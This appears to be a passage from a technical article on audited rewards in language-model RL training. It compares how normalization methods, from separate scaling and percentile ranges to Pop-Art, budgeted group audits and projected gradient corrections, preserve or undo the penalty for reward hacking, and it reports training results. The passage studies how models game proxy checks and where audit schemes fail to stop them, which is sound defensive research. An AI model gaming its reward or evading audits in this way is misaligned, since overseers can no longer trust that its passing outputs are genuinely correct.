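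Even with counting, a variance estimate from 16 catches is off by about a quarter. Old counts also need to fade if hacking changes, which again means choosing a window. The order of updates is harder to get right in practice. Schaul and colleagues warn from experience that it takes care in distributed or asynchronous systems, where one process may change the statistics while another is using them. They want a very large new reward to enter the scale before the learner takes a step, whereas audited training has to keep it out, but a race condition can break either rule.

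### Separate scales for the proxy and the audit correction

Methods such as GDPO give each reward its own scale. With audited rewards, they would divide the proxy reward w by its standard deviation, 0.30, and the correction m(g − w)/p by its own, 6.32. A hack would then gain 1/0.30 = 3.33 from the proxy and lose 2/6.32 = 0.32 on average through the correction, for a total of +3.02, while an honest output would get 0.

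A higher audit rate cannot repair this. With a share h of hacks and no correct solutions, the average for a hack is

1/√(h − h²) − 1/√(h/p − h²)

The second term is smaller than the first at every audit rate below 1 and equal to it at p = 1, so even full auditing would leave hacks and honest failures tied. If 50 of the 90 honest outputs were correct solutions, the proxy would vary more, and a hack's gain on the proxy would shrink to 2.04. On average, a hack would then do worse than an honest failure only at audit rates above 40%.

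Multiplying the normalized correction by 6.32/0.30 = 21 would restore the balance, but it would also undo the separate scaling. Separate scaling is sound when the proxy and its correction share one divisor and other terms, such as a format bonus, have their own, so that spikes in the correction don't shrink those terms. Methods that scale terms separately usually end by normalizing the sum again, and that step would have to be removed.

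### Percentile ranges and the median absolute deviation

A standard deviation is sensitive to outliers because it squares each value's distance from the mean. DreamerV3, an agent that learns a model of its environment and trains inside that model, divides returns by a percentile range instead. According to *Reward Scale Robustness for Proximal Policy Optimization via DreamerV3 Tricks*, the code takes the 5th and 95th percentiles of each batch of returns, keeps an exponential average of each, and divides by the difference between the two averages. It divides only when this difference exceeds 1, so it never magnifies small returns.

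In the example, the 5th percentile is 0 and the 95th is 1, with or without a caught hack, so the range is 1 and the rewards don't change. A caught hack still gets −199, and the average reward for a hack is still −1. Caught hacks don't affect the range because they make up only one output in 1,000, far fewer than the 5% below the lower cut-off. Scaling by the range therefore preserves the average incentive, as centering does, but doesn't reduce the noise.

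Spikes affect the range when the audit rate times the share of hacks exceeds 5%. In the arithmetic puzzle of Li and colleagues, 25.4% of the outputs were hacks at the start and the audit rate was 0.28, so about 7% of rewards were spikes of −5.94. With a pass worth 1.2, the range is 7.14. Once hacking fell below 18%, the spikes would drop out of the lower tail and the range would shrink to about 1.2. As the running average caught up, all other rewards and any later spikes would grow about sixfold. The sign would stay correct, but the step size would jump in the middle of a successful run.

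The evidence on percentile scaling in PPO comes from a 2023 study of 57 Atari games and 35 simulated robot control tasks. The study scaled the advantages by the percentile range and left the critic's targets unchanged. On its own, percentile scaling slightly improved PPO on unclipped Atari scores and slightly harmed it when rewards were already clipped to a small range. None of the tasks has a penalty as rare as one in 1,000 outputs, so the results show at most that the method is a reasonable substitute for ordinary reward scaling.

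The median absolute deviation, another common robust scale, is the median distance from the median. It is zero whenever more than half of the outputs share one reward, as they nearly always do with pass-or-fail checks, and dividing by it is then undefined. In the example, 90 of the 100 rewards are 0, so the median and the median distance from it are both 0. Adding 50 correct solutions does not help, because 60 outputs then have a reward of 1 and the median distance is again 0.

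### Pop-Art and the critic

Pop-Art, a method from van Hasselt and colleagues, rescales the critic's last layer whenever the scale changes. The layer's constant term b becomes (σb + μ − μ′)/σ′, where μ and σ are the old mean and scale and primes mark the new ones. When the first spike moves the running mean from 0.10 to 0.08 and the scale from 0.30 to 2.0, a normalized prediction of 3.0 becomes 0.46, but both represent a raw reward of 1.

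This solves the critic's problem, but the policy still receives spikes of −199 if the code computes advantages in raw units. If the code divides the advantages by Pop-Art's scale, the earlier rule about update order applies to them too. No critic can predict which outputs the audits will select. A single hack's reward has a standard deviation of 19.9, so even a critic that recognized hacks perfectly would need about 400 of them, or 40 batches, to estimate their average reward of −1 to within 1.

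Rescaling also shrinks small signals. Dann and Thangarajah (2021), in *Adapting to Reward Progressivity via Spectral Reinforcement Learning*, built a game that begins as Pong, with rewards of +1 and −1, and switches after ten points to Atlantis, where rewards are roughly 1,000 times larger. Over five seeds, a Pop-Art agent made no meaningful progress beyond the Pong phase. Dann and Thangarajah suggest that once the agent began to reach Atlantis, Pop-Art divided all targets by a large factor and the learning signals from Pong almost disappeared. The experiment does not test this explanation directly, and unlike caught hacks, large rewards are frequent once the agent reaches Atlantis. But the same shrinking occurs in the audited example, where the gap between an uncaught hack and an honest output falls from 3.33 to 0.16 in the critic's units.

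An agent that compressed its targets with a square root did somewhat better in that game. Compression is unsafe for audited rewards, because averaging compressed values and converting back does not recover the true average. Under the square-root function that Dann and Thangarajah describe, without its small linear term, a reward of 1 becomes 0.41 and −199 becomes −13.1. A hack's compressed rewards average +0.28, which converts back to +0.64, while its true average is −1. The logarithmic version in DreamerV3 compresses harder and converts back to +0.88. A critic trained on such targets would value hacks above honest failures. If the critic sees only the prompt, this error just adds noise to the policy's updates, but compressing the rewards themselves would reverse the incentive against hacking.

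Dann and Thangarajah's own method splits each reward linearly into bounded parts. Each part covers one stretch of the number line, with widths 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and equals the fraction of that stretch the reward fills, with the reward's sign. A reward of −199 fills the first seven stretches, which add up to 127, and 56.25% of the eighth, so its first seven parts are −1 each and its eighth is −0.5625. An uncaught hack's reward of 1 has a first part of 1 and zeros elsewhere. The network learns to predict each part, and the method multiplies the predictions by the widths and adds them up. For a hack, the first part averages 0.98, the next six −0.01 each and the eighth −0.0056. The weighted sum is 0.98 − 1.26 − 0.72 = −1, the correct average, although no target exceeded 1 in size.

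The weights in the training loss can differ from the widths, so large rewards need not dominate learning. In Dann and Thangarajah's two extreme games, using the widths as loss weights worked very badly, while balanced weights let their agent progress much further than the alternatives. On six standard Atari games, their agent beat both comparison agents in three and lost to one of them in one. The method suits agents that choose actions by predicted value. A policy-gradient trainer could use it for the critic, but the policy would still receive the sampled spikes.

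### Normalizing first and correcting afterwards

The order of operations can be reversed, so that the code normalizes first and scales by inverse probability last. Nazmus Sakib and colleagues proposed this in a blog post in October 2026, and Li and colleagues prove its properties and test it in training. Let q be the probability of auditing a whole group, and Z a marker that is 1 if the audit takes place. The code computes an output's normalized advantage from the proxy rewards, A_proxy, and, if it audits the group, a second one from the fully audited rewards, A_full. The update uses

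Â = A_proxy + (Z/q)(A_full − A_proxy)

Both advantages are fixed once the group's outputs exist, and Z/q averages 1, so Â averages A_full. This holds whether or not the advantages are divided by the group's standard deviation, because no divisor depends on the random draw Z. The variance is ((1 − q)/q)(A_full − A_proxy)², the same form as for a scaled reward.

In the example, the batch can be split into ten groups of ten outputs with one hack each. A hack's normalized advantage is +3.0 on the proxy and −3.0 under a full audit. With q = 0.01, the hack in an audited group gets 3 − 6/0.01 = −597, and the nine honest outputs in its group get +66 each. On average a hack gets −3.0, the same as under a full audit. The noise relative to the signal is the same as with centered scaled audits, so it again takes about 158 batches to distinguish the average from zero. Every group keeps its normal scale,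 but the audit must check every passing output of a group, and no later step may normalize again, which is why Li and colleagues switched off the trainer's own normalization.

In training, the method suppressed hacking but lost accuracy in one of two tasks. On LeetCode, with a third of the groups audited, late hacking was 0.12%, 3.44% and 0.16% in three seeds, and held-out accuracy was not detectably different from that of Li and colleagues' method. That comparison has little power, because held-out accuracy hardly changed even when hacking was widespread. On the arithmetic puzzle, at an audit rate of 0.28, late hacking was between 0.35% and 2.19%, but Li and colleagues' method solved 8.0 to 11.5 percentage points more of the held-out problems, with a 95% interval above zero in every seed. Unfinished answers don't explain the lost accuracy. In the seed with the most unfinished answers, letting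 them continue to twice the length limit made only 7 of 1,863 correct.

Two control runs by Li and colleagues point to the randomness of the inverse-probability correction and the allocation of audits as the source of the loss, and the same is probably true of per-output scaled rewards. The first run audited every passing answer, which gives the update that the correction reproduces on average. It stayed within about two points of their own method in all three seeds, so the target of the estimate is sound. The second run kept the correction and the same expected number of audits, but audited groups with few passes more often. It recovered 6.8 of the 8.0 points in the one seed tested. This isn't a like-for-like comparison, because they chose the audit probabilities to reduce the variance using 5,250 labelled answers that they did not count in the training budget of 1,498.

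### Audits that need no spikes

Some of the noise comes from auditing outputs that cannot be hacks. In the example, audits are drawn from all 100 outputs, but only the ten that pass the proxy check can score lower in an audit than on the proxy. Auditing 10% of those ten uses one audit per batch, the same as auditing 1% of all outputs. A caught hack then gets −19 instead of −199, and the centered average clearly differs from zero after 14 batches instead of 158. This improvement assumes that the proxy check never rejects a correct output, and it shrinks as more honest outputs pass.

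Raising the audit rate further barely reduces the number of audits needed. When all outputs are audited at random with probability p, the average becomes distinguishable from noise after 160(1 − p) audits, which is 158 at a rate of 0.01 and 144 at 0.1. A higher rate mainly shortens the period in which the policy trains on a misleading signal. Larger batches do the same at a fixed rate.

Li and colleagues drop inverse-probability scaling altogether. Their method, low-pass budgeted audits, sorts the groups in a batch by how many of their outputs pass the proxy check. It audits whole groups, starting with those that have the fewest passes, until it has checked a set share of all passes. A caught hack receives its unscaled full-audit value, which is −1 in the example. With this value, if all the passing outputs in a group are hacks, the audit flips the sign of every advantage in the group without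 changing its size, whether or not the advantages are divided by the standard deviation.

The order in which groups are audited matters because a hack gains most when few other samples in its group pass. In a group of 16, an uncaught hack has a normalized advantage of 3.75 if it is the only pass, 0.97 if it is one of eight passes and 0.25 if it is one of fifteen. Li and colleagues prove that auditing the groups with the fewest passes first minimizes the push toward hacks, provided that a label is worth less in groups with more passes. The result applies to designs that audit whole groups, choose them by pass count and use one fixed penalty. The argument is the same as for filling a knapsack by taking the items with the highest value per kilogram first.

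In the ten groups of ten, every group has one pass, so the order carries no information. Checking 1% of the passes gives a hack an average advantage of 0.99 × 3.0 − 0.01 × 3.0 = +2.94, and the method would have to check more than half of them to reverse the sign. The method works when groups differ. Suppose the hack is the only pass in five of the groups, while each of the other five contains the hack, eight correct solutions and one failure. The hack's advantage is +3.0 in each of the first five groups and +0.33 in each of the others, for a total of +16.7. Auditing the five low-pass groups uses five of the 50 possible checks and brings the total to −13.3. Auditing every group with a probability of 10% uses the same number of checks on average and leaves the total at +12.2.

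The training results follow this pattern. On LeetCode, with a third of the passes checked, late hacking was at most 0.16% in three seeds, compared with 36% to 52% when the code audited groups in random order with the same penalty. Random order also used almost twice as many checks, because the budget is a share of the passes and hacking kept the number of passes high. On the arithmetic puzzle, the method used 28% of the checks that full auditing used and came within about two points of its held-out accuracy.

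The bias allows more hacking at low audit budgets. When the code checked 10% of the passes on LeetCode, late hacking was 40.2% and 45.0% in two seeds, compared with 0.12% and 0.27% when it checked 20%. In one run at the 10% budget, Li and colleagues multiplied the audited groups' change in advantage by 3.1, and late hacking was 0.04%. A modest multiplier on well-chosen groups therefore suppressed hacking where the fixed penalty alone had failed, though it was much smaller than the full inverse of the audit rate, which is 10.

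The method's effectiveness also depends on how hacks are distributed across groups. With the weaker penalty, which treats a caught hack as an ordinary failure, the share of hacks in groups with at least 12 of 16 passes rose from about half to over 80%. Auditing the lowest-pass groups then worked no better than auditing random ones. Auditing a group in which every output is a hack has no effect, because lowering every reward by the same amount leaves every advantage at zero. All the runs started with hacks in about a quarter of outputs and lasted 40 steps, so they don't show whether the method could correct a policy that hacks nearly every time.

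### A separate gradient term

Moya and colleagues keep the audit out of the reward entirely. Training uses the proxy reward with whatever normalizer the code has, and the audits supply a second direction, an estimate of how the parameters would have to change to make hacks more likely:

ĥ = (1/n) Σ (mᵢ/p) eᵢ ∇ log π(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here n is the number of outputs, mᵢ marks an audited output and eᵢ is 1 if the audit finds a hack. The weight 1/p makes the estimate correct on average, and the update subtracts a multiple of ĥ from the ordinary step. In the example, subtracting 2ĥ from the raw proxy gradient gives the full-audit gradient on average. Scaled rewards with centering do the same, but here no spike can enter the normalization statistics. The multiple has to match the normalizer. If the proxy rewards are divided by 0.30, the multiple should be 2/0.30 ≈ 6.7, and keeping it at 2 leaves a net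 push toward hacks.

Their main method, projected audit correction, first removes the part of ĥ that points along the reward gradient. The proxy reward should then keep rising at the same rate, so any probability taken from hacks has to go to correct answers. The proof assumes exact gradients, continuous training and audits that cover all hacks. In the running example, every output that passes is a hack, so the proxy reward and hacking rise in the same direction, and the projection removes all of ĥ. The method needs some correct solutions among the outputs so that it can shift probability to them.

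Their language-model experiment had such a mix. They first fine-tuned a model with half a billion parameters on correct answers, hacks and failures for the digit task, so that 30.5% of its answers were correct and 39.1% were hacks. They then trained for 20 rounds of 16 outputs, with five seeds:

| Share of accepted answers audited | Correct, projected | Hacks, projected | Correct, not projected | Hacks, not projected |
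|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 97.2% | 1.7% | 98.4% | 1.2% |
| 50% | 93.9% | 5.2% | 97.2% | 1.9% |
| 25% | 95.2% | 4.4% | 96.1% | 3.4% |

Auditing a quarter of the accepted answers took 72 audits per run on average, compared with 293 for full auditing. The projection raised mean correctness after five rounds from 65.6% to 85.0%, but brought no gain by the end.

These runs are weak evidence about audits as rare as one in 100, because the code rescales the correction to the length of the ordinary step, or to a small minimum length if that is larger. This cancels the factor 1/p, and a round without a caught hack gets no correction. With 16 outputs, 39% hacks and a quarter of them audited, early rounds average about 1.6 catches, so most of them have a correction. In the batch of 100 at a rate of 0.01, nine rounds in ten would have none, and the tenth could not make up for them with a longer step.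 Fixing the correction's length puts the same cap on the gradient that batch whitening puts on a reward.

Li and colleagues tried the method on the arithmetic puzzle and it failed. They trained all the model's parameters, whereas Moya and colleagues had trained only a small adapter, and the original rule destroyed the policy within one step. Li and colleagues then changed the projection to account for how the AdamW optimizer rescales each parameter. With this version, hacking rose from about a quarter of outputs to 64.80% late in training, and only 18.09% of answers were correct. Without the projection, late hacking was 15.20% and correctness was 26.45%. They point out that each training step still rewards hacks, while the projected correction cannot oppose the reward gradient. The proofs do not cover the adapted version, and each variant had one run, so the result is stronger evidence against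 using the method as it stands on a larger model than against the theory.

### The methods side by side

In the table, "unbiased" means that the advantages, averaged over the random choice of what to audit, equal those under full auditing up to a positive factor, before clipping and the optimizer are applied. The largest rewards are those for a caught hack in the example, after any normalization.

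| Method | Unbiased? | Discourages hacks in the example? | Largest reward | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centering only | Yes | Yes | −199 | Learning rate must suit the reward's units |
| Proxy or frozen statistics | Yes | Yes | −664 | A floor under the scale, or a reference set |
| Scale from earlier batches | Yes | Yes | −31.6 once settled | Stored statistics and a starting guess |
| Separate scales for proxy and correction | No | No | −28.3 | A second set of statistics |
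| Percentile range | Nearly, while spikes are under 5% of rewards | Yes | −199 | Stored percentiles |
| Pop-Art on the critic | Does not change the policy's rewards | Yes, with centering | −199 for the policy | Rewriting the critic's last layer |
| Normalize, then correct | Yes | Yes | −597 | Audits of whole groups, no later normalization |
| Centering, with 10% of passing outputs audited | Yes, if the proxy rejects no correct output | Yes | −19 | None in the example |
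| Low-pass groups, fixed penalty | No | Only if it checks over half the passes | −1, or −3.0 after division | A larger audit budget |
| Gradient correction without projection | Yes, if the code does not rescale it | Yes | No spike in the reward, weight of 100 in the gradient | A second gradient per step |
| Projected audit correction | No | No, the projection removes it | As above | A second gradient and the projection |
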